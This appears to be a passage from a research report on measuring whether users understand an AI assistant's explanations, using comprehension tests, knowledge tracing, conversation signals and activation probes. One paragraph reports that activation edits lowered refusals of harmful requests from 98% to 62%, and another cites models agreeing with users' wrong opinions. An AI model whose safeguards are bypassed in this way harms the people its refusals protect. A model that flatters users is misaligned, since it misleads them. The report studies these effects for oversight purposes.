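A prediction question can also be too easy. Balepur and colleagues asked their students four types of question about their code. Students who used the agent did worse than those who used the chatbot on three types, but about the same on the fourth, which asked how the site would behave if someone changed a given piece of code. Balepur and colleagues suspect that these questions were too easy, or that people can work with an agent and still learn how a site behaves without learning its code. For the engineer,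 "what happens if the script finishes normally?" would be a poor prediction question, because both kinds of engineer would answer it correctly.

**Acting on the advice** comes closest to what the company cares about. It is the only one of the four tests that shows whether she can carry out the recovery as well as describe it. It also takes the most work, because someone has to set up a test database and the exercise might take her twenty minutes.

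Success at a task can still hide poor understanding. When Balepur and colleagues had the students extend their websites without the agent, its former users did about as well as the others despite understanding their code less, because the agent had left them with better code to start from. Similarly, the engineer might recover the column from a nightly copy that another team happens to keep, and pass without learning about the option. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a study by Shen and Tamkin in which professional engineers learned a new programming library. Those who had AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz but were not significantly faster at the task, so timing their work would not have revealed the difference.

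### Who should write and mark the questions

The generator is the wrong choice to write and mark the test, even though it has the whole conversation at hand. If its message treated the option as something the engineer already knew about, it has no reason to include a question on it, and would more likely write one about which column the script removes. If she then wrote that the team could restore the automatic backup, the generator might mark the answer correct because its own message gave the same impression, and so discard the new evidence about her understanding.

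A better arrangement is to have a separate model, in a new conversation, compare the script with the assistant's reply and list every condition the reply leaves out. The model then writes a question about each omission that could matter. The software produces the answer key by running the script on a test database without the option and checking whether a copy appears, so the key doesn't depend on any model's reading of the code. If she answers in free text, the marker receives the key and her answer, but not the reply that misled her.

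Balepur and colleagues divided the work in a similar way. The students' agent ran on GPT-4.1, while GPT-5.2 helped write the comprehension questions. For questions about what was in a student's code, the correct choices came from the code itself, and GPT-5.2 wrote only the wrong ones. For questions about what the code did, GPT-5.2 filled in fixed templates that a professional web developer had reviewed. Two students who had never seen the code then tried 12 questions and got 38% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording did not give the answers away. This was a small check, but any company could run a similar one in an afternoon.

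Model-written questions can reveal gaps that a careful reader overlooks. In *Reading comprehension questions can uncover textbase holes*, Matuschak (2023) describes using them on a section of a linear algebra textbook. Several were about passages that Matuschak had not taken in at all, despite trying to read carefully. Unlike ordinary hard questions, these hardly made sense, because Matuschak also lacked the knowledge needed to understand what was being asked. A user who replies "I don't understand the question" may therefore have such a gap, although a badly written question would produce the same reply.

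### From an answer to a probability

*Bayesian knowledge tracing*, a method from tutoring software, allows for the fact that people sometimes answer wrongly despite understanding, or guess right without it. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on simulated learners, credits knowledge tracing to Corbett and Anderson (1994).

The method needs three numbers before the answer arrives. The prior p is the probability that the user knows the fact. The slip rate s is the chance that someone who knows it answers wrongly, and the guess rate g is the chance that someone who doesn't know it answers correctly. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability that she knows it:

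after a right answer: p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

after a wrong answer: ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

Suppose 40% of engineers with her background know that the backup needs an option, and the question has a slip rate of 0.10 and a guess rate of 0.20. If she answers correctly, the probability that she knows it rises from 0.40 to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or 0.75. If she answers wrongly, it falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.08.

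A second formula allows for learning between questions. If t is the chance that someone who did not know the fact has now learned it, the probability p becomes p + (1 − p)t. Suppose she answers wrongly, the software shows her the line that runs the backup, and 70% of people learn from that. The estimate rises from 0.08 back to about 0.72, so the software should ask again before she approves.

If an alarm goes off whenever a user answers a question wrongly, its miss rate is the guess rate and its false-alarm rate is the slip rate. The 1,000 engineers at the start of this section answered a question with exactly these rates, but 90% of them understood. A wrong answer therefore lowers the probability that an engineer understood only from 0.90 to 0.53. Since more than half of those who answer wrongly did understand, the software should respond with an explanation or another question rather than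 an accusation.

Answers to open questions are harder to guess. With a guess rate of 0.05, a right answer would raise the first engineer's probability from 0.40 to 0.92 instead of 0.75, which may justify the trouble of marking free text. A right answer to a second multiple-choice question would also help, raising the probability from 0.75 to 0.93, provided that a lucky guess on the first question does not make a lucky guess on the second more likely. That condition would fail if the same telltale phrase gave away both answers.

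The company has to measure the slip and guess rates by testing people. For the slip rate, it could ask the question to colleagues who have used the option successfully and count their errors. For the guess rate, it could ask colleagues who have never seen the script and count their correct answers.

### Signals that users give without a test

Users also react to messages without being tested, and software can easily record these reactions. Linguists use the term *grounding* for the process by which people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of grounding in logs from two AI services, WildChat and Bing Chat, and compared them with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages, and its labels matched people's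 fairly well.

Several kinds of message suggest trouble. In a *repair*, the user corrects a misunderstanding, as in "I meant the orders table". In a *reformulation*, the user rewords the same request. In a *restart*, a form of abandonment that can be detected in logs, the user leaves and comes back within 30 minutes with a repaired or reworded version of the same request. A *follow-up*, by contrast, builds on the reply, for instance by asking for more detail, and Shaikh and colleagues count it as a sign of success.

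Repairs and reformulations together made up about 23% of users' turns with the AI services, but only about 7% when a person played the assistant. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions were restarts. Trouble also tends to continue. On WildChat, 12% of users' first turns signalled a problem of this kind, compared with 30% of turns immediately after one that did. On Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%.

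The assistants did little to prevent this. They asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users had to do so in 6% of theirs. In 45% of turns, the assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. This may cover several readings of the request, but it leaves the user to find the right one.

Shaikh and colleagues also trained a forecaster, a small language model that reads only the user's message and predicts how the user's next message will go. Its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini prompted with a few examples. The forecaster is a weak sensor, but it can act before the assistant replies.

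RIFTS, a benchmark built with the forecaster, contains 1,740 real opening requests. The model should ask for clarification on some, such as code pasted with no instruction, offer a follow-up question on others, and just answer the rest. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed only an answer and on 2% of those that called for clarification or a follow-up question.

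Habit, more than inability, kept those models from asking. When the forecaster predicted trouble and the software added an instruction to ask, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54%, twice the score of the best unaided model. The benchmark favours this remedy because it contains only requests whose outcome a similar forecaster had predicted correctly. The models are also several generations old.

The more serious limitation of these signals in the engineer's case is that a repair usually means the assistant misunderstood the user's request. Here the assistant understood the request well enough, but the engineer misunderstood the reply. If she writes "Great, so we can always undo it", the labelling scheme would probably count this as an acknowledgement, one of its signs of success, even though the message reveals her misunderstanding.

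Usually the engineer will write nothing. Suppose that 1,000 engineers receive the message and 100 misunderstand it. Of those 100, 20 know they are confused, and 10 of them write back. The other 80 have an illusion of understanding or a false belief, and only 4 of them write back. Of the 900 who understood, 90 write back out of interest. That leaves 896 silent engineers, of whom 86, or 9.6%, misunderstood. This is barely below the 10% rate among all 1,000, so silence is almost no evidence that an engineer understood. The sensor also misses 76 of the 80 engineers who didn't know that anything was wrong.

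How users approve edits may be somewhat more informative. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, agent users who sometimes accepted edits without review by sending the next prompt averaged 62% on the comprehension questions. Those who accepted edits file by file averaged 78%. But the groups had only six and seven users respectively, and the file-by-file group already knew more about web programming.

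The time a user takes to approve is just as hard to interpret. Someone who approves quickly may be an expert or may have skipped the message, and someone who approves slowly may have been checking carefully, confused or on the phone.

### Feeling understood and getting a sound answer

An assistant could try to prevent misunderstandings by asking about the user's needs before it answers. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such questions change what users do next. Each of the 180 participants made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, each with three stated requirements. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers.

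The researchers had prepared all the responses in advance. Each participant received one sound response and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock without help might receive a plan that allowed this but had the lock arriving in two weeks, although the brief required installation within one.

| | No clarifying questions | Two clarifying questions |
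|---|---|---|
| "The assistant understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time reviewing a response | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Accepted sound responses unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty responses unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The higher rating for feeling understood can't reflect more correct answers, because both groups received the same share of faulty responses. The feeling was partly justified, since the responses followed the preferences participants had just stated. But participants seem to have taken this as a sign that the responses met their requirements too. Participants who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty responses when the fault was in a part of the decision they had been asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere.

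The last two rows of the table also suggest that the questions did not make people worse at telling sound responses from faulty ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 points without questions and 24 with them. The questions instead changed how readily people accepted any response, much as moving an alarm's threshold trades false alarms for misses. A company that counted every response accepted without changes as a success would conclude that the questions had worked very well.

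Among participants who had answered questions, review time did not differ significantly between faulty and sound responses, so it would not have helped detect misunderstanding.

Afterwards, the researchers explained each planted fault and asked whether the participant had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed nothing had kept 92% of the faulty paragraphs, and those who said they had suspected a problem without identifying it had kept 90%. Some of the second group may have remembered a suspicion only once they knew there was a fault, but vague doubts still seem to show rarely in what people accept. Asking the engineer "Which part of this are you least sure about?" might bring out some of these doubts, and would be better than asking "Is that clear?"

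The participants were asked about the assistant's understanding of them, not their understanding of the answer. They also faced no consequences from the lock. Someone about to delete her company's data may check more carefully.

### Simulated learners

Testing people is slow, so some researchers have a language model play the user. Most simulated users have no explicit record of what they know. Lee and colleagues built KnowSim to add this record. It breaks a topic into small concepts and notes which ones a person must grasp before others. It then tracks whether the simulated user is unaware of each concept, struggles with it, partly understands it or knows it well.

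After each turn, a language model labels how well the assistant explained each concept, and fixed rules update the record. A good explanation moves a concept up one level. A passing mention can only move it from unaware to struggling. A concept's level can't rise far above the levels of its prerequisites, and when a reply contains too much new material, the simulated user absorbs less of it. One of the resulting scores, *knowledge gain*, is the total number of levels gained across all concepts during the conversation.

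To validate KnowSim, Lee and colleagues collected 705 sessions in which people at three levels of knowledge discussed mathematics problems or expert questions with different assistants. They then compared pairs of assistants, or pairs of ways of explaining, and checked whether the same one did better in KnowSim's results as in the human results. Excluding pairs for which the human results barely differed, the two agreed on 27 of 37 comparisons in mathematics (73%) and 26 of 35 on expert questions (74%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

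KnowSim did best with novices, agreeing with people on all 13 comparisons in mathematics and 10 of 12 on expert questions. For intermediate mathematics users, it did no better than chance. On the one score that simpler simulators could also produce, KnowSim agreed with people on 77% of 22 comparisons and the best of those simulators on 73%, which is one comparison fewer. Most of the human results were ratings, and only the mathematics sessions included a test before and after.

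These are averages over groups, so they don't show that KnowSim can measure what one engineer believes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that estimating an individual's starting knowledge from an open conversation remains difficult. Also, none of KnowSim's four levels represents a false belief, and its rules never let a concept move down a level. If an explanation leaves the user wrongly believing that there is an automatic backup, KnowSim can at worst record no gain.

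A simulated user's answer is not external evidence either, because the software computes it from the transcript. It has the same limit as any other sensor that reads only text. If the model labeling the assistant's reply marks "backup" as well explained, the simulated engineer will pass the test even though the real engineer fails it.

Simulation is more useful before any real user is involved. A company could try five versions of an explanation on simulated novices and experts, discard the worst, and test the rest on people. In KnowSim's comparison of nine models, 65% of the concepts explained to simulated novices were wasted because the novice lacked a prerequisite or was overloaded. Simulated advanced users already knew 89% of the concepts explained to them. Developers can use results like these to look for likely problems, but Lee and colleagues warn against replacing human studies with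 the simulator.

### What the measurements cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. If the question about the copy takes 30 seconds, asking 1,000 engineers takes more than eight hours of their time. It finds 80 of the 100 misunderstandings, so finding each one takes about six minutes, plus the time spent on 90 false alarms. That is well worth it if a lost column means days of work, but far too long if the script only renames a log file.

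Interruptions also lose their effect with repetition. In Anthropic's experiment with approval requests, testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing 50 or more requests, and there is no reason to expect comprehension questions to fare better. An engineer who gets a question before every change will start clicking the first plausible choice, which raises both the slip rate and the guess rate. Passive signals avoid this problem, and it seems sensible to keep direct questions for irreversible changes.

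Both approaches raise privacy problems. A file of wrong answers shows what each employee does not know, and a manager could use it in a performance review. Employees who suspect this will look up the answers first. Logging pauses and rewordings is less intrusive while people work, but they may not know it is happening. Shaikh and colleagues add that an assistant that asks more questions may lead users to disclose sensitive information unintentionally. The company could store only whether each answer was right, delete that record after the approval, and keep it from anyone who evaluates staff.

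Testing a user's understanding can also change it. Matuschak's confusing questions led to rereading, which filled the gap in understanding. The engineer might open the script as soon as she sees the question about the copy. That would be good for her and the database, but her final answer would no longer show what the message alone taught her. The software should therefore record her first answer separately, particularly if researchers want to use the results as training labels for a probe.

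Finally, users learn to pass the checks without understanding the output. Balepur and colleagues hid their scoring rules from students to limit this, and they let everyone use the restricted chatbot in the last task partly because a ban on AI is hard to enforce. An engineer can paste the question into another assistant, or hear from a colleague that the answer is always "nowhere". If this raises the guess rate from 0.20 to 0.60, a right answer raises the estimate from 0.40 to only 0.50, instead of 0.75. Writing fresh questions from each new script would slow the decline, as would sometimes asking about a script that does make its backup automatically.

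## Building a probe for the model's picture of the user's understanding

Testing the engineer takes her time, and the result arrives only after she has read the message. A trained probe takes none of her time because it scores activations the generator has already computed. To train the probe, the company needs labeled example conversations, and it first has to decide what the labels should describe.

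### Two labels that produce two sensors

A probe learns to predict whatever its labels record. The *outcome label* records whether the user understood, based on a test she takes without AI help. The *assumption label* records whether the model assumes she understood, based on how it behaves towards her. The two labels conflict in the engineer's conversation because she misunderstood, but the assistant treats her as someone who knows about the backup option.

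The assumption label doesn't require testing the user. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the model's *revealed belief*. They add a follow-up request whose answer depends on the attribute they are studying, and have another model judge what the answer takes for granted. For instance, the model's answer to a question about where to renew a driving licence reveals which country it thinks the user lives in.

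In the backup case, the company could add "Write my checklist for tonight's run" to the conversation and generate ten replies. A checklist that explains the backup option suggests that the model thinks the engineer doesn't know it, while one that says "run it with your usual backup option" suggests that the model thinks the engineer does. The request itself must not bias the replies, as seemed to happen when Choi and colleagues asked Llama models for a story about the user and the main character was almost always female.

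They also found that the two labels differ in practice. On PRISM, a set of real conversations whose participants had filled in a survey, their best tool for reading the model's picture of the user matched the user's real gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief 73%. It also predicted the revealed belief better than a probe trained on the users' real gender.

An outcome probe is meant to detect misunderstandings, while an assumption probe shows what the generator took for granted. Both can read the same activations. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) does this with AI agents that sometimes ask for clarification. At the same position in the text, one probe predicts whether the agent will ask, and another predicts whether the request is ambiguous.

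### From conversations to a trained probe

Suppose 50 engineers each discuss 20 scripts with the assistant, and 100 of the 1,000 conversations end in a misunderstanding. The engineers answer a test question after each conversation, and their answer determines the outcome label. With the earlier slip rate of 10% and guess rate of 20%, more than half of the "misunderstood" labels would be false.

Two questions work much better. If their errors are independent and the company keeps only the conversations where both answers are right or both are wrong, it has 73 conversations labelled as failures, 9 of them mislabelled, and 733 labelled as sound, 4 of them mislabelled. It discards the other 194, which seems worthwhile.

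Many researchers have instead had a language model write the conversations, but probes trained on these may work poorly on natural ones. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* trained probes on prompts that stated an attribute of the user outright. For Llama 3.1 8B, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on more prompts of that kind but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Part of the drop may come from a change in labels, because the natural conversations were labeled with the model's own beliefs. Still, a probe trained on conversations in which invented engineers say they are new to databases may learn little more than to detect such statements.

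The generator computes a separate list of activations for every *token* (a word or part of a word) at every layer, so the company has to choose which list to read. The activations at the end of the engineer's question can show how the generator represents her understanding as it starts its reply, and those at the end of the reply can show how it represents her understanding by then.

A probe that reads activations at only one token is fragile. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that a typo in that token disturbs its activations strongly enough to break the probe. The disturbance fades within a few tokens, so reading slightly later avoids the problem.

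Researchers usually choose a layer by training a probe on each one and comparing the probes on conversations kept out of training. The layer that does best on familiar material may not do best on new material. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which examines errors models make when calling other software, found that probes on middle layers could detect types of error missing from their training data.

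The probe itself is usually a *logistic regression*. If h is the list of activations at the chosen position, the probability of a misunderstanding is

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The term w·h multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. With activations of 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8, and b = −1, the total is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. Training finds the weights and the constant that minimise

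−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖².

The sum runs over the training conversations, and y is 1 for a misunderstanding and 0 for a sound case. The sum is large when the probe gives the true labels low probabilities. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has 5,120 activations at each position. With a weight for each and only 1,000 conversations, a probe without the penalty could almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they were random. Its score on the training data therefore doesn't show whether it has learned to detect the model's picture of the user's understanding.

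The company has to test the probe on conversations where both the engineer and the script are absent from its training data. Otherwise the probe could score well by recognising an engineer's phrasing, or the vocabulary of a script that most people get wrong. Suppose the company sets aside 10 engineers and 4 scripts. Ignoring dropped conversations, it trains on the 640 conversations between the other 40 engineers and the other 16 scripts, tests on the 40 that pair a new engineer with a new script, and leaves out the 320 that mix old and new. Those 40 contain only about four misunderstandings, so the company can divide the engineers and the scripts into five groups each and repeat this for all 25 pairings of groups, which uses every conversation once as a test.

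A probe could still pass by detecting how difficult a script is for readers in general. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a linear probe can predict from a model's activations how hard people find a question. The company should therefore also calculate the AUROC separately for each script, so that it compares only engineers who discussed the same script and faced the same difficulty.

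### What researchers have read so far

Much of this work goes back to *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations with invented users of a given age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. They added the words "I think the education of this user is" (or another attribute) to each conversation and trained probes on Llama 2's activations at the last token. Probes on the best layers were 94% to 98% accurate on held-out conversations, with 96% for education.

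Those conversations came from the same synthetic collection as the training data, so the figures are weak evidence about real users. In a later talk, Viegas (2024), one of the researchers, asked whether such a probe captures attributes of users or only of their words. The example was a probe that classifies a user as wealthy when the user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" Similarly, a probe could classify an engineer as an expert because she pasted an expert's comment into her question. A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what simpler methods would achieve, which is why *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares such scores with an estimated floor and ceiling.

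Programming skill is closer to what the company needs. In an informal experiment with Gemma 2 9B, a probe correctly classified 88% of test prompts as coming from an expert or a novice Python programmer. But ChatGPT had written the prompts, and the probe did poorly in conversations with several turns. It also classified punctuation alone as coming from an expert.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used a simpler method, without training a classifier. They averaged a model's activations over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", did the same for sentences typical of novices, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the activations, and a user's expertise score is how far the model's activations lie along it. Across 20 professions, users who named a relevant job nearly always scored higher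 than users who named an unrelated one.

General expertise is still too coarse a measure for the backup case, because a very good engineer may never have seen this script. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) examines beliefs about particular facts, such as whether the Great Wall of China is visible from space. GPT-5-mini played users who believed a claim, rejected it or were unsure, and then talked about something else for three to six turns. A probe on Qwen3-8B identified the user's belief in 81.7% of conversations about facts that were not in its training data, compared with 57.9% for a classifier that used only word frequencies.

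When the researcher blocked the model's access to the message that had revealed the belief, accuracy fell to about 40%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. So the model seems to look up the belief when it needs it rather than carry it through the conversation. If the assistant's software trims old messages to save space, a probe may lose the signal.

A separate probe for whether the claim was *true* stayed above 80% under the same blocking, so the model represents the facts and the user's belief about them at least partly separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises work by Zhu and colleagues, who found a similar separation in stories about characters with false beliefs. A probe for the engineer's misunderstanding depends on this separation, because the model has to represent both "the backup needs an option" and "she thinks it doesn't".

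In the backup case, the assistant's own message creates the false belief. The nearest work on beliefs that change during a conversation is about persuasion. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on roughly 100 synthetic conversations per category and applied them after every turn. One test set came from conversations in which people tried to persuade each other to give to charity. Its main label recorded the outcome, which was whether the person decided to donate. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 write extra conversations in which persuasion failed.

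In the human conversations, the probe separated successful from failed persuasion best around the middle, when people tended to be persuaded. In synthetic conversations from another dataset, it separated them perfectly at the second-to-last turn. In one conversation where persuasion had failed, its estimate wrongly jumped at the end, when the participants wished each other a nice day. A probe for understanding could easily make a similar mistake, giving a high estimate when a user who hasn't understood says "Thanks, that's clear!"

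### Learning from the model's own assumptions

All these probes need a new classifier for each attribute. Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, instead trained a single *decoder* to answer questions about any attribute. It starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers feed it that model's activations in place of ordinary text, together with a question such as "What does the model believe is the user's gender?" They trained it on tens of thousands of examples covering 74 attributes, keeping only examples in which the model's behaviour showed the intended belief. They held back six other attributes for testing.

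The decoder often did better than asking the model directly, particularly about gender. On PRISM, with Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder identified users' real gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking. With the 70B version, the decoder was right 47% of the time, and asking was right 26% or 6% of the time, depending on the format. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, though two models are weak evidence for a trend. For less sensitive attributes, asking the model a multiple-choice question often worked well.

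Their definition of a user attribute explicitly includes knowledge of a particular fact, which is what the company wants to read, but they tested attributes such as gender, age group, country and occupation. Several of the same researchers have since developed a related method. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from a compressed version of its activations.

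*Belief Self-Distillation*, from September 2026, compresses the model's picture of its user into 128 numbers that researchers can read and edit. It uses two frozen copies of the same model. The first copy processes a conversation, and a matrix A turns its activations h into a short vector v = Ah. The second copy receives only a multiple-choice question about the user. A matrix B transforms v, and the result is added to the second copy's activations h′, giving h′ + Bv. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy answers as the model does when it has the whole conversation. Because the second copy doesn't receive the conversation, any information it uses from the conversation must come through v.

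On three models with seven or eight billion parameters, simple probes could read the model's beliefs from v almost as well as from the full activations. However, the method's training labels come from the model's own answers about the user, which may not match its behaviour. If the model describes an engineer as experienced but writes to her as if she were a beginner, the method learns that she is experienced, whereas the belief revealed by the model's behaviour is that she is a beginner.

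### Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting its output. To test whether the generator uses the information a probe detects, researchers edit the activations, as in concept injection, and check whether the output changes. If u is the direction that represents "this user knows the option", they replace the activation h with h − αu while the model writes its reply, where α sets the strength of the edit. If the new reply explains the option, and edits of the same size in random directions don't have this effect, the model's picture of the user's knowledge probably influences what it leaves out.

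Chen and colleagues did this for 30 questions per attribute. When they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, a chatbot that had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii claimed there were no direct flights. Probes trained on the added sentence were slightly more accurate, but directions from probes trained at the end of the user's message changed the answers more reliably, in 93% to 100% of cases compared with 80% to 93%. The added sentence prompts the model to form a judgement, which may not be the one it uses when it writes its reply.

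Belief Self-Distillation was designed for such edits. On Llama 3.1 8B, writing a new belief through B changed the model's answers about the user 78% of the time, compared with 21% for an edit of the same size to the ordinary activations and 13% for a random edit. Edits through B also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time. Making the model's belief about the user's intent more benign reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%, while changing its belief about the user's gender had no more effect than random edits. So the model's picture of its user can influence whether it helps, as well as how it words its help. Anyone who can edit the activations can use this to weaken the model's safeguards.

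Researchers can also remove a signal instead of adding one. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared conversations with and without hints about the user's demographics. They found that removing a hint's internal signal could suppress the hint's influence on the model's recommendations, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics.

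The results for expertise are mixed. Fuentes and Mueller could make answers more technical or simpler by moving the activations along their expertise direction. But *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with users' wrong opinions regardless of the expertise those users claimed, and concludes that the models do not represent authority internally. A model may adapt its vocabulary to a user's expertise without that expertise affecting whether it contradicts them. The company therefore has to test directly whether the assistant mentions the option.

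A failed edit is hard to interpret. In *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, edits had no reliable effect on the model's answers, even though the probe could detect the user's belief. The directions for different facts had little in common, so there may be no single direction for "the user believes this". The edits may also have been too crude, or the model too small.

### Nobody seems to have probed for understanding itself

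A search of work up to December 2026 found no probe trained on test results showing how well individual users understood an explanation they had just read. Existing probes detect who users are, how expert they seem, what they believed beforehand, or whether someone persuaded them.

The closest work is *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma, 2026), which used mathematics questions where each wrong option is paired with the misconception that would lead a student to choose it. On topics the probes had not been trained on, probes on six models identified the right misconception out of 23 in 41% to 47% of cases. Always naming the most common misconception would have been right 9.6% of the time. The probes did nearly as well when the models had processed only the question, without the answer options.

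However, these labels are attached to questions rather than individual students, so such a probe might indicate that people tend to think backups are automatic, but it would give the same reading for everyone who received the same message. Kavuri and colleagues looked at a dataset with records of individual students, but it held only 463 responses from six students and did not show which options they chose.

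Other researchers have used suitable labels with different methods. *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (2024) and *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) both train a whole language model to predict from a tutoring conversation whether the student will answer the next task correctly. *BEDA* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts what the other speaker in a dialogue believes, with labels collected by asking that speaker after every turn. The speakers are language models, but a company could use the same design with engineers.

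The missing study is therefore feasible, but there are reasons to expect modest results. The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) notes that confusion and misconceptions are harder to infer from a conversation than mastery of individual items. It also sensibly proposes judging any such estimate by whether it changes what the tutor does next.

### What the probe still shares with the generator

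An assumption probe doesn't rely on the model's verbal report. If it reads the model's activations at the end of the engineer's question, before the model has written its message, it also avoids the model's commitment to that message. But any error in the model's picture of the user will carry over into the probe's output.

Suppose the generator assumes that 700 of 1,000 engineers know about the option and that the other 300 don't. Of the 100 engineers who misunderstand, 90 are among the 700. The company uses an assumption probe that identifies the generator's assumptions perfectly, and flags the 300 engineers assumed not to know about the option. This catches 10 of the 100 misunderstandings and wrongly flags 290 of the 900 engineers who understood. The probe's AUROC for detecting misunderstandings is therefore 0.39, worse than guessing. Flagging the other 700 instead raises the AUROC to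 0.61 but produces 610 false alarms.

Errors in the user model are common enough to matter. Fuentes and Mueller found that a model's estimate of a user's expertise can shift when the only change is that the user mentions a high or low income. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), models inferred users' gender and race from stereotypical interests, and for some groups they kept the inference even after users stated their identity. Models may also be poor at tracking what someone has learned. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) argues that they cannot reliably estimate a learner's skills from their history of interactions.

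An outcome probe can avoid some of these errors. For example, the engineer may have asked where the script stores its backups, which someone who had used the option would know. The generator processed those words even if it drew the wrong conclusion from them, so the probe could learn that engineers who ask this often misunderstand the reply. But it can't use information that isn't in the transcript.

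### When the probe and the test disagree

An assumption probe is most useful alongside a test of the user's understanding. If the probe indicates that the generator assumes the engineer knows about the option, and her answers show that she doesn't, the company has found both the misunderstanding and its likely cause.

| What the generator assumed before replying | Engineer's test after the reply | Likely explanation | Response |
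|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the option | Passes | The assumption was right | None |
| She knows the option | Fails | The user model was wrong | Correct the assumption and explain the option |
| She doesn't know it | Passes | The message explained it, or she knew already | None |
| She doesn't know it | Fails | The message explained it badly or not at all | Rewrite the message |

The test alone would have flagged both kinds of failure without distinguishing them. If the assistant's model of the user was wrong, asking it for a clearer message might produce a better-written explanation with the same omission.

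The diagnosis is less reliable than the probe's accuracy suggests. Suppose the test has found 80 real misunderstandings, 72 caused by a wrong assumption and 8 by a badly written message. A probe that is right 90% of the time in both groups will attribute about 66 cases to a wrong assumption, nearly all correctly. It will attribute about 14 to the message, but only half of those correctly, because about 7 are wrong-assumption cases it misclassified and about 7 are real message cases.

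To check a diagnosis, the company can tell the assistant that the engineer has never used the backup option and have it write the message again. If the new message explains the option, the wrong assumption probably caused the omission. If the option is still missing, the assistant may have overlooked it in the script, and correcting its picture of her would not have helped.

### A probe on the generator or on another model

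The company could also give the transcript to a second model and train a probe on its activations. Jaipersaud and colleagues trained probes this way, using Llama 3.2 3B to process conversations between people or between GPT models. A second model requires extra computation, but it works with any assistant, including one whose activations the company cannot access. This may be the only option for a company that rents its assistant from a large AI developer.

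As with a second judge, the second model's errors are unlikely to be fully independent of the generator's. Belief Self-Distillation found that three models from different developers represented users in similar ways. Researchers used a simple rotation to transfer a belief about a user from one model to another, and the receiving model adopted it in 53% to 54% of the cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation. Models that represent users similarly could well make similar mistakes about them, although this result doesn't show that they do.

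A second model also can't show what the generator assumed. If its probe indicates that the engineer probably misunderstood, the company still doesn't know whether the assistant misjudged her or explained the option badly. It makes sense to train the second model's probe on outcome labels, since it is meant to find misunderstandings, and the generator's probe on assumption labels, since only the generator's activations can show what it assumed. A company with access to both models could compare the probes' results before the engineer approves anything. If the generator's probe shows that the assistant assumed she knew the option, and the second model's probe predicts that she has misunderstood, the company has good reason to have the software ask her where the backup is.

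## Checking that a probe adds something

Suppose the company trains a probe to tell which engineers know about the backup option, and it is right 95% of the time on conversations kept out of training. In many of those conversations, the engineers who don't know about the option write "I'm new to this database", and those who do know about it mention it by name. A program that counts words could separate the two groups without access to the model. The probe could therefore reach 95% by detecting the same wording, whether or not the model represents what each engineer knows. A probe that relied on wording would probably fail on the engineers who matter most, the ones who never mention how much they know.

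The company therefore needs a text classifier to compare the probe with. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the usual choice, *TF-IDF* (term frequency–inverse document frequency) with logistic regression. TF-IDF turns each text into a list with one number per word. The number is higher the more often the word occurs in that text, and lower if most texts contain it. The regression then learns a weight for each word, just as a probe learns a weight for each activation. The study also tries pairs of adjacent words, short runs of characters and the length of the text alone, and uses whichever does best. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds 14 surface statistics, such as sentence length and punctuation, and the average of the numerical codes that represent the words before the network processes them.

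### Floor, ceiling and headroom

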